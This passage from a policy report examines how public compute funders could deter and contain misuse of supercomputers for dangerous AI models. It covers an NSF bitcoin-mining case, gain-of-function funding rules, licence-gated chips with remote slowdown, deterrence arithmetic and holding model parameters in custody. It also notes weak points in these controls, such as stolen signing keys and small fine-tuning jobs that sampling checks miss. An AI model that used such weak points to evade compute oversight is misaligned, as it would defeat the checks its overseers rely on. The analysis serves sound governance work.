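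The case shows that American remedies can be used against a person who misuses free computing time. It ended in an agreement, so there was no ruling on how much money NSF could have recovered. Other countries may treat similar conduct as a crime without sending anyone to prison. CoinDesk's *Ex-Employee at Australian Science Agency Avoids Prison After Mining Crypto on Supercomputers* (2021) describes a former contractor who mined about $7,000 of cryptocurrency.

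In the bitcoin case, the user's first explanation was false, so a funder who suspects that someone is training a dangerous model should treat a call to the person responsible as only the start of an inquiry. The second centre might have missed the mining without the first centre's warning, so operators should share warnings. Freezing the whole group's accounts was a sensible precaution, but it also stopped the work of colleagues who are not accused of anything in either report of the case. Operators should restore innocent users' access as soon as they can.

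Bitcoin mining was also an unusually easy breach to judge, because it was not part of any approved project. A model that can design toxins is harder to judge, because it may fit its declaration exactly and, as noted earlier, current terms rarely forbid such a capability.

### How biology funders threaten dangerous work

Biology funders have tried to prohibit a type of research based on its likely result. The White House's executive order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (5 May 2025) required federal agencies to pause or end funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until new safeguards were in place. The term covers experiments that could make a pathogen or toxin more harmful to people.

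The executive order on biological research also directed agencies to put tougher terms in their contracts and grants. Akin's *Trump Executive Order Tracker* (2025) and Mondaq's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research Trump EO Tracker* list these terms. Recipients must certify that they do not take part in dangerous gain-of-function research in foreign countries. A recipient that breaches the terms may immediately lose its funding and be excluded from federal life-science grants for up to five years. The government may also treat a researcher's violation as a violation by the university. Compliance counts as material to the government's decision to pay, which would make a False Claims Act case easier to bring.

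On 18 June, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, gave institutions 12 days, until 30 June, to review all their projects and report any dangerous ones (Elliott, 2025).

The detailed rules have been less stable. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* says that a broader policy from 2024 was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, the day after the order. Institutions had already prepared for it. The order gave the White House science office 120 days, until early September, to revise or replace that policy. NIH's *News & Announcements* told researchers that the change superseded NIH's implementation of the 2024 policy. In September 2025, Elliott still described a pause that would last until new safeguards were in place. It is uncertain whether a full replacement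 has since taken effect.

A computing funder could copy the certification and the review of existing projects. It could also define forbidden work as the order does, by what the work might produce, regardless of the researcher's intent. This is similar to the list of dangerous capabilities proposed earlier.

Making the university answerable also helps because it employs the investigator and can require training or check a project before the funder hears of a problem. In the forged-approvals case, the university found one of the forgeries in a routine audit, told the inspector general and returned a $1.6 million award. But a severe penalty could discourage a university from reporting its own mistakes. The 2015 report describes a Massachusetts university that found serious financial problems with its NSF awards, failed to tell the agency for more than two years and later paid $2.7 million to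 settle. A computing funder should promise lighter treatment to institutions that report a breach promptly.

The comparison fails in other ways. Work on a dangerous virus needs samples, a suitable laboratory and trained staff, so losing federal money may well end it. A group that loses its GPU-hours can continue on rented chips, and the fine-tuning example from earlier would need only about three GPU-hours. Losing access to life-science grants for five years would hardly affect a software start-up that had never applied for one. The funder would have to exclude such a company from computing awards and other public support instead.

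### Chips that need permission to run

A funder could also try to make some breaches impossible. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari describes chips that need a licence, a short signed message that an authority renews at intervals. Each chip would also hold a computing allowance that falls as the chip works. When the allowance or the licence ran out, the chip would stop or slow down. In one design, an expired licence would cut a GPU to 1 per cent of its normal speed. Intel already uses a similar idea commercially, selling processors with features that customers pay to unlock.

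*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) makes a more ambitious proposal to seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that would inspect everything that enters or leaves. The second processor could require a licence for any run above a set amount of computing. It could also require regular capability tests during training and stop the training if the model scored too high. Owners might have to install an update every three months to keep the chip working.

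Off-switches inside chips are not ready for a public supercomputer. Ansari considers them technically plausible but notes that no working prototypes exist, and expects their development and spread to take years. Suspending a cloud customer's account, by contrast, is already routine.

The extra circuits themselves might cost little. One design uses 10,000 small security blocks, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would use about 0.5 per cent of the transistors on an H100. Redesigning the chip and replacing working machines would cost more. A processor that inspects all of a chip's traffic might also slow it down, but Ansari found no published figure for the slowdown.

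A mechanism for stopping a run can itself be attacked or misused. Blocks spread across a chip are exposed to attack, while a lone guard processor is a single point of failure. Whoever controls the licences could also stop the machine, so a criminal who stole the signing key might be able to shut down a national research service. The owner of a licence system would have to protect that key at least as carefully as the models.

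Ansari considers central control the main objection to remote disablement, because many states would refuse to give a foreign authority that much leverage. Isambard-AI uses chips from an American company, so a British minister might reasonably ask who could switch them off. Petrie and colleagues accept that a worldwide system for controlling computing could invite abuse. They suggest requiring several states to approve any rule, which they argue would reduce the danger.

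Even a perfect licence system could not determine a user's intent. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a model searching for flaws in software, where the chip cannot detect whether the user wants to repair the flaws or exploit them.

If a funder trusts its operator, the scheduler already does much of what these mechanisms would do. An allocation is a licence with an expiry date and a limit on GPU-hours, and the operator can change it in minutes. Like attestation, special chips would be more useful when the funder provides cloud credits, or between countries that distrust each other.

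### When a penalty exceeds the gain

Without such chips, a funder has to rely largely on deterrence. Someone who weighs costs against benefits has reason to obey the rules if

p × F > G

where p is the chance that the funder detects and penalises a breach, F is the cost of the penalty to the person, and G is the gain from the breach.

The bitcoin case shows that even a small chance of detection can deter misuse. The coins were worth at most $10,000 when the inspector general first reported the case. If the miner had expected to repay the $152,000 of computing when caught, a 7 per cent chance of detection would have made mining unprofitable on average. He probably thought that he would not be caught or would not have to repay.

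Suppose the project from earlier, which uses 50,000 GPU-hours, secretly trains a commercial model in its large run of 20,000 GPU-hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, the group gains $40,000 of free computing. If the funder discovers the run, the group must repay the $40,000 and loses the other 30,000 GPU-hours, worth $60,000, so the penalty is $100,000. The funder therefore needs more than a 40 per cent chance of detecting and penalising the breach to make it unprofitable on average.

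The table uses the sampling odds calculated earlier and assumes that a check always detects a breach. Its last row covers a three-GPU-hour fine-tuning job with an assumed gain of $1,000.

| Breach and checks | Chance of a penalty | Expected penalty | Gain | Deterred? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large run; 2% of jobs checked | 2% | $2,000 | $40,000 | No |
| Large run; ten picks by GPU-hour | 99.4% | $99,400 | $40,000 | Yes |
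| Large run; ten picks, but the funder imposes the penalty half the time | 49.7% | $49,700 | $40,000 | Yes, narrowly |
| Small fine-tuning job; ten picks by GPU-hour | 0.06% | $60 | $1,000 | No |

If a funder checks only 2 per cent of jobs, the penalty for the large run would have to exceed $2 million to deter a breach. The funder can achieve the same deterrence far more cheaply by choosing which jobs to check according to their GPU-hours. Repeating ten segments takes at most 640 GPU-hours, or $1,280 at $2 per GPU-hour. A funder should usually spend money on better checks before it threatens larger penalties.

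The third row matters because agencies often impose less than their investigators recommend. The bitcoin miner's exclusion was half the recommended length. In another case in the 2015 report, the inspector general recommended five-year debarments for two professors who had hidden second full-time jobs abroad. NSF proposed the debarments but then took no action. NSF OIG's *OIG Semiannual Report* (2005) records an earlier refusal, in which NSF cited the rule that agencies may not use debarment as a punishment. Debarment is meant to protect the government from people it cannot trust, so a funder cannot simply lengthen it until it is enough to deter breaches.

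The penalty for the small fine-tuning job would have to exceed about $1.7 million, which few students or small companies could pay. A funder could threaten to penalise the whole university instead, but the person tempted to break the rules might care little about the university's losses, and thousands of innocent colleagues would suffer. Choosing sensitive projects for closer checks, whatever their size, would raise the chance of detection without punishing innocent people.

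The formula also assumes that people weigh the consequences of a breach. A careless group does not know it is committing one, so it needs clear rules and testers more than threats. Petrie and colleagues also point out that terrorists may not care about punishment.

Large penalties need strong evidence. In the base-rate example, only about one alarm in 310 was genuine. An alarm can justify a question, and perhaps a short pause, but the funder should not recover money or end someone's access until a person has examined the case.

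### When a copy has already left

A penalty can recover money or remove a user, but it can't retrieve a model that has been copied elsewhere. Copying the 8-billion-parameter model described earlier over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take just over two minutes. Even if the operator then deleted every file on its own machine, the copy would remain.

The funder can still limit the damage. It can ask the group to say who has received the parameters, require their deletion and ask the home institution to search its own computers, as the bitcoin miner's institution did. If the model can find software flaws, the funder can warn the companies that need to repair them. These steps depend on cooperation and are of little use once strangers have downloaded the model.

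Custody means keeping a model's parameters on the public machine until reviewers have tested the model. The researchers could run the model there, study its answers and write their paper, but they could not download the parameters. If the tests found no listed capability, the operator would release the parameters. If they found one, the funder could offer access through a controlled service while the researchers appealed.

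Current rules on backups are ordinary precautions against lost files, but they encourage people running a training project to copy parameters elsewhere, perhaps before anyone has tested the finished model. Isambard-AI, ACCESS, Baskerville and Empire AI all make users responsible for backing up their own data, and Kolev requires Discoverer's users to export theirs within 30 days after a project ends. Under a custody rule, the operator would have to make the backups instead. Five full checkpoints of an 8-billion-parameter model, at 112 gigabytes each, would take up 560 gigabytes, which is a small amount of storage for a supercomputer.

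The funder would also need a clear right to hold the files. Bristol can halt a transfer to protect its legitimate interests, and Discoverer can lock data that do not match the approved purpose. Neither power was clearly meant for routinely holding models from projects that have followed the rules. Under Empire AI's terms, stored data belong to the investigator and the project. Holding a model need not change who owns it, but applicants should agree to the hold before they receive any computing time.

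Researchers would have good reasons to object to the hold. A delay could make a student miss out on a publication or a start-up lose a contract, and a funder that never finished its review would in effect suppress the work. The hold should therefore cover only projects on sensitive subjects and have a deadline, perhaps 14 days after the run ends. If the testers had found nothing by then, the group would get its model. A store of dangerous models would also attract thieves, so the operator would need to limit which staff could read the files and log each access.

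Petrie and colleagues describe a stronger version, in which the hardware encrypts the parameters before they leave the chip's sealed case. Only approved devices could decrypt them, so a hospital could run a model on its own server without being able to pass it on. This version needs the same undeveloped hardware as their licences. A public operator can start with file permissions and limits on outgoing transfers, which protect less well against a dishonest administrator but are available now.

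Custody is most useful when a model is expensive to reproduce. A group that left its parameters with the operator but kept its code and data would need another 20,000 GPU-hours to repeat the large run in the example, which would cost $40,000 at the price used above. Repeating the three-hour fine-tuning job would cost $6. For a job that small, holding the model achieves little unless the operator also holds the dangerous data and those data are not public.
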